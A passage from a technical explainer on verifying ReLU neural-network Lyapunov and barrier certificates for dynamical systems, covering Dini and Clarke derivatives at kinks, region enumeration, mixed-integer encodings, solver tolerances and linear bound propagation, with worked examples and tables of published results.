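For the epidemic benchmarks, which have three to ten variables, the claim to certify the whole domain is justified if that domain is the full range [0, 1] for each variable. When a variable is 0, its rate of change can't be negative, and when it is 1, recovery makes its rate negative, so no trajectory leaves the box. The usual caveat about the excluded neighbourhood of the equilibrium still applies.

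## What replaces the derivative where a ReLU certificate has kinks?

On the border between two activation regions, a ReLU network has a different slope on each side and no gradient, so the condition ∇V(x)·f(x) < 0 is undefined there. A verifier can instead use the rate at which V changes in the direction the system moves. If the vector field is continuous, the verifier can bound this rate using the gradients of the regions that meet at the border. Discrete-time conditions compare two values of V and need no derivative, but they don't check the motion between time steps.

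The borders can't be ignored, even though they have zero volume. *Discontinuous Dynamical Systems* (2009), a tutorial on nonsmooth stability theory, warns that trajectories don't always avoid kinks. For example, V = |x₁| + |x₂| has a kink at every point of the x₁-axis, and under the system x₁′ = −x₁, x₂′ = −x₂, the trajectory from (1, 0) stays on that axis forever.

### A wrong derivative at a kink

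Keep the same V, which is a ReLU network with four neurons, and change the system to

x₁′ = −x₁ − 1.5x₂ and x₂′ = 1.5x₁ − x₂.

Every trajectory spirals into the origin, but V is not a Lyapunov function for this system. At (1, 0) the velocity is (−1, 1.5), so after a short time h the state is about (1 − h, 1.5h). V is then about 1 + 0.5h, rising at a rate of 0.5.

Automatic differentiation gives a different answer. The network computes |x₂| as ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(−x₂), and libraries such as PyTorch set the derivative of ReLU at 0 to 0. The computed gradient at (1, 0) is therefore (1, 0), and the computed Lie derivative is −1.

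The regions on either side of the kink reveal the mistake:

| Region | Gradient of V | Rate of change of V | Limit at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ > 0, x₂ > 0 | (1, 1) | 0.5x₁ − 2.5x₂ | 0.5 |
| x₁ > 0, x₂ < 0 | (1, −1) | −2.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ | −2.5 |

The trajectory moves into the upper region, so 0.5 is the correct rate. In that region the rate is positive wherever x₁ > 5x₂. A solver can therefore find a violation such as (1, 0.1), where V rises at a rate of 0.25, without evaluating points on the kink.

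### The Dini derivative and the Clarke gradient

The upper Dini derivative makes "the rate in the direction of motion" precise:

D⁺V(x) = lim sup, as h → 0 from above, of [V(x + h·f(x)) − V(x)] / h.

The lim sup is the largest value that the quotient keeps approaching as h shrinks. If D⁺V is at most zero everywhere along a trajectory, V never increases along it. Where V has a gradient, D⁺V is the ordinary Lie derivative.

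A ReLU network has finitely many polyhedral regions, so a short enough step from x along f(x) stays inside one of the regions that touch x. The formula then simplifies to D⁺V(x) = g·f(x), where g is the gradient of V on that region.

To use this directly, a verifier would have to work out which region the step enters. The Clarke gradient removes that need by including every candidate. It is the set of all weighted averages of the limits of gradients at nearby points. For a ReLU network, these are the weighted averages of the gradients of the touching regions. At (1, 0) the set contains the vectors (1, s) with −1 ≤ s ≤ 1, and the corresponding rates run from −2.5 to 0.5. PyTorch returns the vector with s = 0.

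The largest of these rates is the Clarke derivative. The Dini derivative never exceeds it, a fact that *A robust Lyapunov criterion for non-oscillatory behaviors in biological interaction networks* (2020) uses to handle nonsmooth Lyapunov functions. A weighted average of rates can't exceed the largest of them, so it is enough to evaluate the gradients of the touching regions. The decrease condition for a ReLU candidate becomes:

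for each activation region with gradient g, g·f(x) < 0 at every x ≠ 0 in the region, borders included.

Testing every touching region is stricter than necessary, because the trajectory enters only one. The difference is small when the vector field is continuous. If V decreases throughout the inside of each region, its rate of change on the border is a limit of negative numbers, so it is at most zero. The strict condition then rejects a candidate only if the rate is exactly zero somewhere on a border.

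Checking for decrease only inside the linear regions can miss instability if the vector field is discontinuous. Suppose x′ = −x everywhere except on the x₁-axis, where x′ = x. Then |x₁| + |x₂| decreases inside all four quadrants, but the trajectory from (1, 0) goes to infinity. A controller that switches abruptly can cause the same kind of failure.

### How Hyperlyve checks a ReLU Lyapunov function

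In Hyperlyve, Yarbrough and colleagues work region by region. They first enumerate the regions, starting with the network's first layer. Each neuron in that layer turns on or off at a hyperplane, and these hyperplanes cut the domain into polyhedra. From one polyhedron, the search crosses a face by flipping the neurons that switch there, then solves a linear program (optimisation of a linear function under linear constraints) to check whether the new polyhedron has an interior. It continues until it finds no new polyhedra.

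When the search crosses a face, it has to flip all the neurons that share that face. In the network for |x₁| + |x₂|, ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(−x₁) both switch at the line x₁ = 0, and flipping only one of them gives an activation pattern that holds only on that line.

Inside each polyhedron, the input to each second-layer neuron is an affine function of the state, so these neurons also switch between active and inactive at hyperplanes, and the same search works again. Polyhedra from different parents don't overlap, so separate processor cores can handle them independently.

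Checking that V is positive takes finitely many evaluations, because V is affine on each region and so has its minimum there at a vertex. If V is zero at the origin and positive at every other vertex, it is positive everywhere else in the domain. For |x₁| + |x₂| on [−1, 1]², each region is a unit square, and V is 0, 1, 1 and 2 at its vertices. The origin has to be a vertex of the regions around it, because otherwise V would be affine along some line segment through the origin and couldn't be positive on both sides.

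To check the decrease condition, Hyperlyve computes an affine upper bound on g·f(x) and tightens it with linear programs over the region. If the bound isn't negative, Hyperlyve splits the region's bounding box.

The tool's predecessor, described in *HyParLyVe* (Wayment, Yarbrough and colleagues, 2026), was less rigorous at this step. It handled networks with one hidden layer and maximised g·f(x) with an optimiser that starts from sampled states. *HyParLyVe* says the optimiser is guaranteed to find the global maximum, but finitely many samples can't guarantee this for a general nonlinear f. The later paper describes the earlier method as sound only in the limit of dense sampling.

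Hyperlyve's enumeration treats a polyhedron as empty if the largest ball that fits inside has a radius below a small threshold. It therefore never applies the decrease test to nonempty regions that thin.

### Does decrease inside the regions prove convergence?

Yarbrough and colleagues prove that the system is asymptotically stable if V is positive definite and decreases strictly inside every region, which seems to make the borders between regions irrelevant.

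By continuity, these assumptions give only D⁺V ≤ 0 on the borders. As with smooth functions, this non-strict inequality guarantees stability but not convergence. *Piecewise structure of Lyapunov functions and densely checked decrease conditions* (2020) states the same distinction for the Clarke derivative.

A zero rate on a border can be harmless. Changing 1.5 to 1 in the earlier example gives x₁′ = −x₁ − x₂ and x₂′ = x₁ − x₂. In the region where both coordinates are positive, V = |x₁| + |x₂| changes at the rate −2x₂, which is negative inside the region and zero on the x₁-axis. The trajectory from (1, 0) enters this region immediately, so V still decreases over every time interval.

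The dangerous case is a trajectory that stays on the borders with V constant. Yarbrough and colleagues argue that such a trajectory would have to be a closed orbit made of border pieces, and that its path would then be polyhedral, with corners that a trajectory of smooth dynamics can't have.

This argument works in the plane, where the borders are line segments. A trajectory confined to them can't turn a corner, because its velocity is continuous and never zero away from the origin, so it would have to continue straight and leave the bounded domain. In three dimensions the argument still works close to the origin, where V is constant only along line segments within each border. With four variables, a border can contain a smooth closed curve on which V is constant.

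Here is a counterexample. Let q = 4(x₁² + x₂²) − x₃², and take

- x₁′ = −q·x₁ − x₃²·x₂
- x₂′ = −q·x₂ + x₃²·x₁
- x₃′ = −q²·x₃
- x₄′ = −x₄

with the candidate V = max(|x₁|, |x₂|, |x₃|) + |x₄|. This is a ReLU network, since max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b). The vector field is polynomial, and its only equilibrium is the origin.

The candidate V satisfies every assumption of the theorem. Where |x₁| is the largest of |x₁|, |x₂| and |x₃|, it falls at a rate of at least 2|x₁|³, and the same holds for |x₂|. Where |x₃| is the largest, it never rises. In all three cases, |x₄| falls whenever it isn't zero. Since x₄ = 0 is a border, x₄ is nonzero inside every region, so V decreases strictly there.

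But q = 0 at the point (c/2, 0, c, 0) for any c > 0, so a trajectory that starts there keeps x₃ = c and x₄ = 0 while (x₁, x₂) moves around a circle of radius c/2 forever, and V stays equal to c. Such circles exist for arbitrarily small c, so the origin is not asymptotically stable. Each circle lies in the flat border x₄ = 0 and has no corners, so the theorem is false as stated.

Hyperlyve's computation checks a stronger condition than its theorem requires. A linear program can't exclude the edges of its feasible set, so the upper bounds cover each region and its borders, and a region passes only if its bound is below zero. Together, these give the strict condition from the Clarke gradient, which rules out the circles and any other set on which V could stay constant. Apart from the excluded neighbourhood, the resulting proof is sound without the theorem. In the counterexample, the rate is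 zero on the circles, so no valid bound there can be below zero, and the candidate never passes.

The harmless planar example never passes either. Yarbrough and colleagues also claim completeness, meaning that the tool eventually accepts every valid candidate if there is no limit on how often it can split boxes. That claim requires the extra assumption that V also decreases strictly on the borders.

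### Tangent cones and safe sets with corners

A barrier function has the same problem on the surface B = 0. Safety depends on whether trajectories can leave the set S where B ≤ 0, and we can express this in terms of S alone.

A velocity v belongs to the Bouligand tangent cone of S at x if there are arbitrarily short steps t for which the distance from x + tv to S is negligible compared with t. A closed set S is invariant exactly when f(x) lies in this cone at every boundary point, by the general form of Nagumo's theorem. At the corner (1, 0) of the diamond |x₁| + |x₂| ≤ 1, the cone consists of the velocities with v₁ ≤ −|v₂|. The first spiral system has velocity (−1, 1.5) there, which is outside the cone, so the trajectory leaves the diamond.

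The Clarke tangent cone is stricter than the Bouligand cone, because short steps in the direction v must also nearly stay in S when they start from any nearby point of S. The two cones agree at a corner that points outwards but differ at one that points inwards. For example, if S is the set where x₁ ≥ 0 or x₂ ≥ 0, the Bouligand cone at the origin contains every velocity with v₁ ≥ 0 or v₂ ≥ 0, while the Clarke cone requires both. The velocity (1, −1) is therefore in the Bouligand cone but not in the Clarke cone.

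Over the whole boundary, however, both tests have the same result for the locally Lipschitz vector fields considered here. If the velocity at the origin is (1, −1), it is nearly the same at (−0.01, 0), where it points out of S and fails both tests. A verifier can therefore use whichever cone is easier to compute. For a ReLU network, this is the Clarke cone, because it needs only one linear inequality per region.

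### An exact test for ReLU barrier functions

Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, turn this into a necessary and sufficient condition. With the safe side at B ≤ 0 (they use the opposite sign), S is invariant exactly when

g·f(x) ≤ 0 at every x with B(x) = 0, for each region that the surface B = 0 cuts through or shares a whole face with.

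The new condition doesn't check regions that the surface touches only at a corner or an edge. An earlier exact method by Zhang and colleagues used the Bouligand cone and had to examine every combination of regions that meet. Where n regions share a point, that method examines 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, while the new condition checks fewer than n regions.

The inequality here is not strict. A non-strict inequality would be too weak for a smooth candidate such as B(x) = x³, whose gradient vanishes where B = 0. An affine piece has a constant gradient, so the gradient is zero only if B is constant on the whole region. Ren and colleagues rule out regions where B is zero throughout by assuming that B = 0 exactly on the boundary of S, that B < 0 exactly in its interior, and that S is the closure of that interior.

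Their algorithm visits only the regions along the surface:

1. Take one point from the initial set and one from the unsafe set, and repeatedly halve the segment between them to close in on the surface.
2. Use interval bounds to find which neurons could switch near that place, and test the possible patterns until one gives a region that counts.
3. For each face of the region, solve a linear program to see whether the surface crosses it, and add the regions on the other side that count.
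4. When no new regions appear, minimise or maximise g·f(x) on each piece of the surface, looking for a violation.
5. If the optimiser finds none and the system is nonlinear, send each piece to dReal.

An "unsat" answer on every piece proves that S is invariant. For a linear system, linear programs are enough for step 4, so dReal isn't needed. For a nonlinear system, a floating-point optimiser finds any reported violation. Its point satisfies B = 0 only approximately, so a tiny violation is worth rechecking exactly.

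The search also assumes that the surface is connected. If the safe set is a ring around the unsafe set, its boundary has an inner and an outer piece. A search that starts on the outer piece never reaches the inner one, where trajectories might cross into the unsafe set.

The algorithm can check the initial set without searching every region of the state space. If the set is connected, never meets the surface and contains one point with B < 0, all of it lies on the safe side. The same reasoning applies to the unsafe set.

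Ren and colleagues tested 24 trained candidates on four systems. The initial set was a ball of radius 0.2 around the origin, and the unsafe set was a ball of radius 1 around the point whose coordinates are all 3. The paper gives no unit for the running times, which are presumably in seconds.

| System | Variables | Proved | Disproved | Most regions along the surface | Longest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
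| Arch3 (polynomial) | 2 | 5 | 2 | 348 | 774 |
| Complex (sines and exponentials) | 3 | 5 | 1 | 15,558 | 19,686 |
| Linear4d (linear) | 4 | 5 | 2 | 11,522 | 22,571 |
| Decay (polynomial) | 6 | 2 | 2 | 7,728 | 31,113 |

Zhang and colleagues' method proved only five of the 24, all on the two-variable system. It was inconclusive on 13 and ran out of memory on six. Its five proofs assume that a nonlinear optimiser found the true optimum each time. The new method was faster in every case but one, a network with 128 neurons where both methods took about the same time.

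Finding the regions took far longer than checking them. For the Decay candidate with a single layer of 20 neurons, enumerating the regions took 94% of the total time. In Decay, every state moves straight towards the origin, so a closed set is invariant exactly when it contains the line segment from each of its points to the origin. Even with these simple dynamics, two of the four trained candidates failed this condition.

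Ren and colleagues also criticise earlier verifiers that use a step function as the derivative of ReLU and then apply the theorem for smooth barrier functions, which doesn't cover functions with kinks. The objection to the proof is valid, but the verdicts may still be right. A verifier that allows both possible slopes for every neuron that is switching covers the gradients of all the adjoining regions, so it won't accept a bad candidate, though it may reject good ones. A verifier that uses a single slope at the kink can accept a bad candidate, as the rate of −1 at (1, 0) showed.

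### Discrete time needs no derivative

The discrete-time conditions V(f(x)) < V(x) and B(f(x)) ≤ λB(x) involve only the functions' values, so kinks cause no difficulty. However, the verifier can no longer use the constant gradient within each activation region, because a step can start in one region and land in another. It has to account for the network at both x and f(x).

Discrete-time models often come from a differential equation by Euler's method, which replaces the motion over a time h by a straight step, x⁺ = x + h·f(x). For the scalar system x′ = −x + x³ this gives

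x⁺ = x·(1 − h(1 − x²)).

V = |x| decreases over the step exactly when x ≠ 0 and 0 < h(1 − x²) < 2. With step size h = 0.1, this holds for all 0 < |x| < 1, the same range as in continuous time. With h = 3, it holds only for |x| between about 0.577 and 1. Close to the origin, x⁺ is then about −2x, so the state jumps across the origin and doubles its distance from it. Over the same 3 units of time, the differential equation takes the state from 0.1 to about 0.005. A discrete certificate or counterexample therefore applies to the step map in the query and may not hold for the physical system.

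Even with an exact step map, the discrete-time decrease condition compares V only at the sampled states. In the first spiral system, V = |x₁| + |x₂| is not a Lyapunov function in continuous time. But if the true state is recorded once per unit of time, V drops to at most 39.3% of its previous value at each sample from any starting state, so it satisfies the discrete-time condition. V can still rise between samples. From (1, 0), it climbs to about 1.03 after 0.13 units of time before it falls. If states with V ≥ 1.02 are unsafe, every sample on this trajectory is safe, even though the trajectory briefly enters the unsafe set.

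To close the gap, we need to bound V between samples. In this example, V never grows faster than 0.5V in any of the four regions, so within one unit of time it can rise by a factor of at most e^0.5, or about 1.65. Since the sampled values shrink to zero, the whole trajectory must also converge to zero. With this bound, we can guarantee safety only on a smaller region, because keeping V < 1.02 at all times requires the sampled values to stay at or below about 0.61.

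## How is a ReLU certificate encoded as a mixed-integer program?

A mixed-integer linear program maximises a linear function under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. A ReLU network fits this form if each neuron gets an extra variable that is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off. The solver then searches over states and on/off patterns together, so it does not need a list of the activation regions in advance.

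### One binary variable per neuron

Let a be the input to a neuron and y = ReLU(a) its output, and suppose that a always lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, describe the neuron with a binary variable z and four constraints:

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ a
- y ≤ u·z
- y ≤ a − l·(1 − z)

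If z = 0, the third constraint gives y ≤ 0, so y = 0, and the second then requires a ≤ 0. The fourth becomes y ≤ a − l, which holds because a ≥ l. If z = 1, the fourth constraint gives y ≤ a, so y = a, and the first then requires a ≥ 0. The constraints therefore describe ReLU exactly. A neuron with l ≥ 0 is always on, and one with u ≤ 0 is always off. These neurons are called stable and need no binary variable.

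The bounds l and u usually exist only on a bounded domain, because a neuron's input normally grows without limit as the state does. Guessing a large number instead is unsafe. If the true input exceeds u at some state, the constraints exclude that state, and the solver can miss a violation there. Wu, Kantaros and colleagues (2023) point out in *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* that V has no natural scale to base a guess on, since any positive multiple of a Lyapunov function is also a Lyapunov function. They compute the bounds layer by layer with interval arithmetic.

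### Why loose bounds slow the search

Mixed-integer solvers use branch-and-bound, but they split on the binary variables instead of the domain. The solver first lets every z take any value between 0 and 1. This relaxed problem is a linear program, and its maximum is an upper bound on the true maximum. If the bound is too high to be conclusive, the solver fixes one z at 0 and then at 1, and repeats the process for each case.

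For a single neuron with z relaxed, the last two constraints allow any y up to

u(a − l)/(u − l).

At a = 0 the true output is 0, but the relaxed problem allows an output of 0.5 with bounds of −1 and 1, and 50 with bounds of −100 and 100. Looser bounds therefore give a weaker upper bound on the maximum, and the solver has to split more often.

Tjeng and colleagues measured the effect of looser bounds on a classifier of handwritten digits by replacing l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of |l| and |u|. The mean solving time per image rose from 0.08 to 133 seconds. Including the time to compute the bounds, the total rose from 3.5 seconds to 77 minutes. Wu and colleagues use a single M for a whole network, which makes the bounds looser still.

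Solve time depends more on the number of unstable neurons than on the size of the network. Tjeng and colleagues compared two classifiers with the same 4,804 ReLUs. One had 121 unstable neurons on average and took 3.5 seconds per image, while the other had 546 and took 136 seconds. They also checked a network with over 100,000 ReLUs, but each query covered only a tiny neighbourhood of one image, where most neurons are stable. A Lyapunov check has to cover the whole domain, where many more neurons are unstable. This helps explain why the certificate networks below have only dozens of neurons.

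Even the best possible l and u leave some slack. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (2018) gives the example of a neuron ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5) on the square [0, 1]². At the corner (1, 0) its input is −0.5, so its output is 0, but the relaxed constraints allow 0.25. This happens because the constraints depend only on the neuron's total input, not on the individual coordinates. Extra constraints on the coordinates can close this gap.

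### The decrease check as a maximisation

In discrete time, the controller maps the state x to an input, the dynamics map x and the input to the next state x⁺, and V assigns a number to each state. If all these functions are ReLU networks, V(x⁺) − V(x) is piecewise affine, and a mixed-integer program can maximise it over the domain outside the excluded neighbourhood. If the maximum is negative, the decrease condition holds there. Otherwise the solver returns the worst counterexample.

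*Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* maximises V(x⁺) − (1 − ε₂)V(x) instead, where ε₂ > 0 sets a rate of decrease. This expression is zero at the equilibrium, so the candidate passes if the maximum is zero. In exact arithmetic this check needs no excluded neighbourhood.

The candidate in that paper is a network plus a term |Rx|₁, the sum of the absolute values of the entries of Rx for a trained matrix R. Without this term, the network would most likely be affine around the origin and so negative on one side of it. Mixed-integer programs can't express the strict condition V(x) > 0, so the paper requires V(x) ≥ ε₁|Rx|₁ for some ε₁ between 0 and 1. This doesn't rule out any systems, because any piecewise-affine V that is positive away from the origin can be scaled up to satisfy the new condition.

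The program needs two copies of V, one for x and one for x⁺. The copies share weights but have separate binary variables, because x and x⁺ can lie in different activation regions. In the paper's pendulum example, V has 16 hidden neurons, the controller has 4 and the network for the dynamics has 10. That makes 2 × 16 + 4 + 10 = 46 binary variables, before removing those for stable neurons and adding a few for |Rx|₁ and the limits on the control input.

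### A piecewise-linear example

Take V(x) = |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) and the system

x⁺ = 0.5x + ReLU(x − 0.5) − ReLU(−x − 0.5).

This map has slope 0.5 for |x| < 0.5 and 1.5 for |x| > 0.5, and its equilibria are −1, 0 and 1. The program contains six ReLUs, two in the dynamics and two in each of the two copies of V.

On 0.1 ≤ x ≤ 0.9, interval arithmetic shows that x⁺ lies between 0.05 and 0.85, so five of the six neurons are stable. The remaining one is y = ReLU(x − 0.5), with l = −0.4 and u = 0.4. The change in V is x⁺ − x = −0.5x + y, and there are two cases:

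- If z = 0, then y = 0 and x ≤ 0.5. The maximum is −0.05, at x = 0.1.
- If z = 1, then y = x − 0.5 and x ≥ 0.5. The maximum is also −0.05, at x = 0.9.

V therefore falls by at least 0.05 on every step that starts in this interval, and the same holds for the mirrored interval. If we extend the interval to 1.1, the second case has its maximum at x = 1.1, where V rises by 0.05, and the solver returns that state as a counterexample.

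On the original interval, the solver doesn't need to split on z. The relaxed problem allows y up to 0.5x − 0.05, so the change in V is at most −0.05, which is the true maximum. With loose bounds of −10 and 10, the relaxed problem allows a change as large as 4.75, and the solver has to try both values of z. One neuron has only two cases, but 46 neurons have about 70 trillion on/off patterns. Solvers normally rule out most of these without checking each one.

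### Why continuous time is harder

The Lie derivative multiplies the gradient of V by f(x), and the gradient depends on which neurons are on. For a network with one hidden layer, it is the sum over neurons of

wᵢ·zᵢ·(Wᵢ·f(x)),

where Wᵢ contains the neuron's input weights and wᵢ is its output weight. Each term multiplies a binary variable by a function of the state, so the expression isn't linear.

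If f is piecewise affine, the solver can still handle the product s = z·t of a binary z and a quantity t between L and U, because four linear constraints describe it exactly: s ≤ U·z, s ≥ L·z, s ≤ t − L(1 − z) and s ≥ t − U(1 − z). Each further layer adds products of several binaries. If f is smooth but nonlinear, the problem stays nonlinear even after the solver fixes every binary. A discrete-time program can confine the nonlinearity to the single constraint x⁺ = f(x).

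The encoding is sound at kinks. When a neuron's input is exactly 0, both z = 0 and z = 1 satisfy its constraints, so the encoding covers the slopes on both sides.

### Replacing smooth dynamics with piecewise-linear ones

Most physical models are smooth, so they need a piecewise-linear substitute. An Euler step of length 0.5 for the scalar system x′ = −x + x³ gives the map f(x) = 0.5x + 0.5x³. The piecewise-linear map in the example above approximates it with an error of at most 0.0625 on [−1, 1].

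Without an error bound, the proof applies only to the substitute for f. Suppose we fit a slightly worse substitute, with an outer slope of 1.4 instead of 1.5. It stays within 0.084 of f on [−1.05, 1.05], and |x| decreases under it at every state in that interval except the origin. But f(1.05) is about 1.10, and every trajectory of f that starts beyond 1 diverges.

*Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* has this limitation because it fits a network to simulated data and reports only the mean squared error, about 10⁻⁴ for a quadrotor with 12 state variables. V sometimes rose along trajectories of the original model, although the quadrotor always eventually settled. In simulations of a planar quadrotor under the original model, 9,996 of 10,000 flights reached the goal. These simulations are good evidence for the controller, but they don't prove that it stabilizes the original model.

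An error bound extends the proof to the true map. Since |x| changes no faster than x does, V after the true step is at most 0.0625 higher than after the substitute step. The substitute lowers V by more than that for 0.125 < |x| < 0.875, so V decreases under the true map there too. A constant error bound always leaves a region around the equilibrium where this argument can't prove a decrease, because the substitute's decrease in V shrinks to zero there. Chen, Fazlyab and colleagues (2021) take this approach in *Learning Region of Attraction for Nonlinear Systems*. They approximate the dynamics with a piecewise-linear network, bound the error, and search for a Lyapunov function that remains valid despite it. Their V is quadratic, so the search for counterexamples is a mixed-integer quadratic program.

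Wu and colleagues divide the domain into boxes and compute affine lower and upper bounds on f for each one, instead of using a substitute network. The program then lets x⁺ take any value between these bounds. If this looser problem has no violation, neither does the true system. If the solver finds a violation that disappears under the true f, they split the box and compute tighter bounds.

How well this works depends on the affine bounds. On [0.1, 0.9] the curve f is convex, so it lies below the straight line joining its endpoints. That line is below x by at least 0.0495 throughout the interval, which proves decrease for the true map without any splitting. Wu and colleagues also give a general bound that uses only a Lipschitz constant. At x = 0.9 it allows x⁺ to reach 1.42, although the true value is 0.81, so the solver would have to split the interval. (Whether f itself describes the physical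 system is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

### What solver tolerances do to the proof

A mixed-integer solver works in floating-point arithmetic. It accepts constraints violated by less than a small tolerance and values of z that are close enough to whole numbers. Large bounds magnify the effect of an error in z. If the solver accepts z = 10⁻⁶ as zero and u is 1,000, a neuron that should be off can output 0.001. These errors mainly cause spurious counterexamples.

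False proofs are the greater danger. The solver can report a maximum of zero when the true maximum is slightly positive, because it doesn't round its upper bounds outwards as dReal does and it stops once the upper bound is close enough to the best value found. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* accepts a candidate when the largest violation is on the order of 10⁻⁶.

In the piecewise-linear example, a check that accepts any rise in V of up to 10⁻⁶ would accept V = |x| on [0.1, 1.000001], because V rises by only 5 × 10⁻⁷ at the right end. This candidate is invalid because trajectories that start above 1 diverge. A delta-complete solver must return "delta-sat" for every δ, but a mixed-integer solver can accept the candidate because of its tolerance.

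The usual remedy is to use the ε₂ term to require V to fall by a margin well above the tolerance. If the violation is at most 10⁻⁶, V still falls wherever V exceeds 10⁻⁶/ε₂, which gives practical stability. The margin makes a false proof unlikely but doesn't rule one out, because nobody has bounded the accumulated rounding error. Ruling one out takes exact arithmetic or a separately checkable proof, which a later section covers.

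### Results from 2020 to 2024

The first neural certificates of this kind were for systems that were already piecewise linear. *Counter-example guided synthesis of neural network Lyapunov functions for piecewise linear systems* (2020) used a mixed-integer program to compute the largest violation, and trained the network to reduce it. *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Hybrid Systems* (2020) used a mixed-integer quadratic program to check candidates for systems that switch between modes.

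A year later, *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* added a neural controller and learned dynamics. It compared adding counterexamples to the training set with training to directly reduce the worst violation. The times below are averages for training and verification together, on fairly small domains.

| System | State variables | Binaries for hidden neurons | Adding counterexamples | Reducing the worst violation |
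|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 46 | 8.4 s | 224 s |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 72 | 948 s | 1,005 s |
| 3D quadrotor | 12 | 116 | none within 5 days | 65.7 h |

The planar quadrotor's time of 948 seconds excludes two runs that timed out after six hours. Larger domains took much longer, up to three hours for the pendulum and a day for the planar quadrotor.

Wu and colleagues used the original equations instead of learned dynamics, and excluded states whose coordinates are all below 0.1 in absolute value. They also ran their method with dReal in place of the mixed-integer solver.

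| System | State variables | Largest coordinate in the domain | Mixed-integer solver | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 12 | 8.1 s | 6.0 s |
| Path tracking | 2 | 3 | 9.8 s | 421 s, with 60% of runs succeeding |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 1 | 0.9 h | none within 2 h |
| Planar aircraft | 6 | 1 | 13 h | none within 24 h |

The aircraft result is invalid because it came from the code that Yang and colleagues found to exclude far too many states. The cart-and-pole result is valid, but the certified region is small. If the reported sizes are volumes, the region averages 0.021, or 0.13% of the box, and the excluded neighbourhood takes up 0.0016 of that. Much of the speed comes from a gradient-based search that finds most counterexamples before the solver runs. When the solver had to find them all, the pendulum took over 300 seconds instead of 8.

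Mandal, Amir and colleagues certified that a spacecraft reaches a docking area without entering unsafe states in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024). Their certificate must be at most 1 on the initial states and higher on the unsafe ones, and it must fall by at least 10⁻⁷ per step until the spacecraft arrives. They used Marabou, an SMT-style network verifier that searches over the same on/off choices, with its back end for the mixed-integer solver Gurobi.

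The system has four state variables, and its dynamics are linear, so they need no binary variables. The controller has two layers of 20 neurons and the certificate has two layers of 30, which makes 160 binary variables. To keep every constraint linear, the encoding replaces the round docking area with a square inside it and the nonlinear speed limit with a linear approximation.

Training the certificate directly succeeded in only one of 25 runs, each limited to 12 hours. Fixing its value in advance on the docking area and the unsafe set made it feasible to cover starting positions up to 3 metres from the target in each coordinate. Chaining five certificates, each leading into the region certified by the previous one, extended the range to 11 metres. The fastest chain took 5.7 hours.

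The required decrease of 10⁻⁷ is a tenth of the violation that *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* attributes to numerical tolerance, so the proof depends heavily on the solver's accuracy. A decrease this small also guarantees arrival only within about ten million steps for each unit that V has to fall, although similar controllers docked in 50 to 60 steps in simulation. Mandal and colleagues trained towards a decrease of about 10⁻⁴ at the samples, so they may have been able to verify a larger margin.

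Yang and Dai, who had both worked on *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*, switched from mixed-integer programs to the verifier α,β-CROWN for their 2024 paper. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* gives two reasons for the change. Mixed-integer solvers make little use of graphics processors, and they handle only problems with special structure, such as fairly shallow piecewise-linear networks. α,β-CROWN also accepts smooth activations and dynamics, and it can bound tens of thousands of subdomains at once.

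## How do linear bounds and domain splitting check a certificate?

Linear bound propagation bounds a certificate condition above and below by affine functions of the state over a whole box. The lower function's minimum over the box is easy to compute, and if it is positive, the condition holds at every state in the box. Otherwise, the verifier splits the box in two and checks each half. The method was developed to check image classifiers, and its best-known implementation is α,β-CROWN, the verifier that Yang and colleagues used.

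### Lines above and below each operation

A computation graph breaks a function into elementary steps such as sums, products and activations. Affine steps need no approximation. For every other step, the verifier takes the range of the inputs and finds affine bounds that hold on that range:

- If a lies between l < 0 and u > 0, ReLU(a) is at most u(a − l)/(u − l), the same line as in the relaxed mixed-integer program. It is at least αa for any α between 0 and 1.
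- Where a curve is convex, the chord between its endpoints lies above it and every tangent lies below it. Where it is concave, the roles swap. Tanh is convex for negative inputs and concave for positive ones, and so is sine between −π and π. On a range that includes both parts, the verifier looks for lines, usually tangents, that don't cross the curve.
- If a ≥ l and b ≥ m, the product ab is at least m·a + l·b − l·m, because (a − l)(b − m) can't be negative. The upper ends of the two ranges give another lower bound and two upper bounds. Together these are the McCormick inequalities.

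For the scalar system x′ = −x + x³ and V = |x|, the Lie derivative on [0.1, 0.9] is −x + x³. The cubic is convex there, so it lies below its chord, 0.91x − 0.09. Therefore

−x + x³ ≤ −0.09x − 0.09 ≤ −0.099.

This bound equals the true maximum, at x = 0.1. Interval arithmetic gave an upper end of 0.629 on the same range, and without pruning it needed five boxes to finish the proof. The line does better because both terms are still expressed in x when they are added, so they can cancel. (Writing the derivative as −x·(1 − x²) and using the product bound gives the same line.)

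### Working backwards through a network

A network's output is a weighted sum of the activations in its last layer. To bound it from below, the verifier replaces each activation by its lower line if the weight is positive and by its upper line if the weight is negative. The result is affine in the previous layer's activations, so the same step applies again, until only the state x is left:

F(x) ≥ a·x + b.

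The minimum of the right side over a box has a closed form. Each coordinate takes the lower end of its range if its coefficient in a is positive, and the upper end if it is negative. One such pass takes about as much computation as a gradient. The input ranges for the hidden neurons come from running the same procedure on the earlier part of the graph, or from interval arithmetic, which takes less computation.

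The two-neuron function from the section on dReal shows the effect. Write s(z) = 1 − tanh²(z) for the derivative of tanh, and z = 1 − x. The function's derivative is then −2s(2z) + 3s(z), and for x in [0, 1] it is never below 1. Interval arithmetic could guarantee only −0.74. Two lines that hold for z in [0, 1] are

- s(2z) ≤ 1.06 − 0.92z,
- s(z) ≥ 1 − 0.59z.

The first term has a negative weight, so it needs the upper line, and the second needs the lower one. The sum is

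−2(1.06 − 0.92z) + 3(1 − 0.59z) = 0.88 + 0.07z,

which is at least 0.88, so the derivative is positive on the whole interval without any splitting. The slopes 1.84 and −1.77 nearly cancel.

### Bounding the gradient of V

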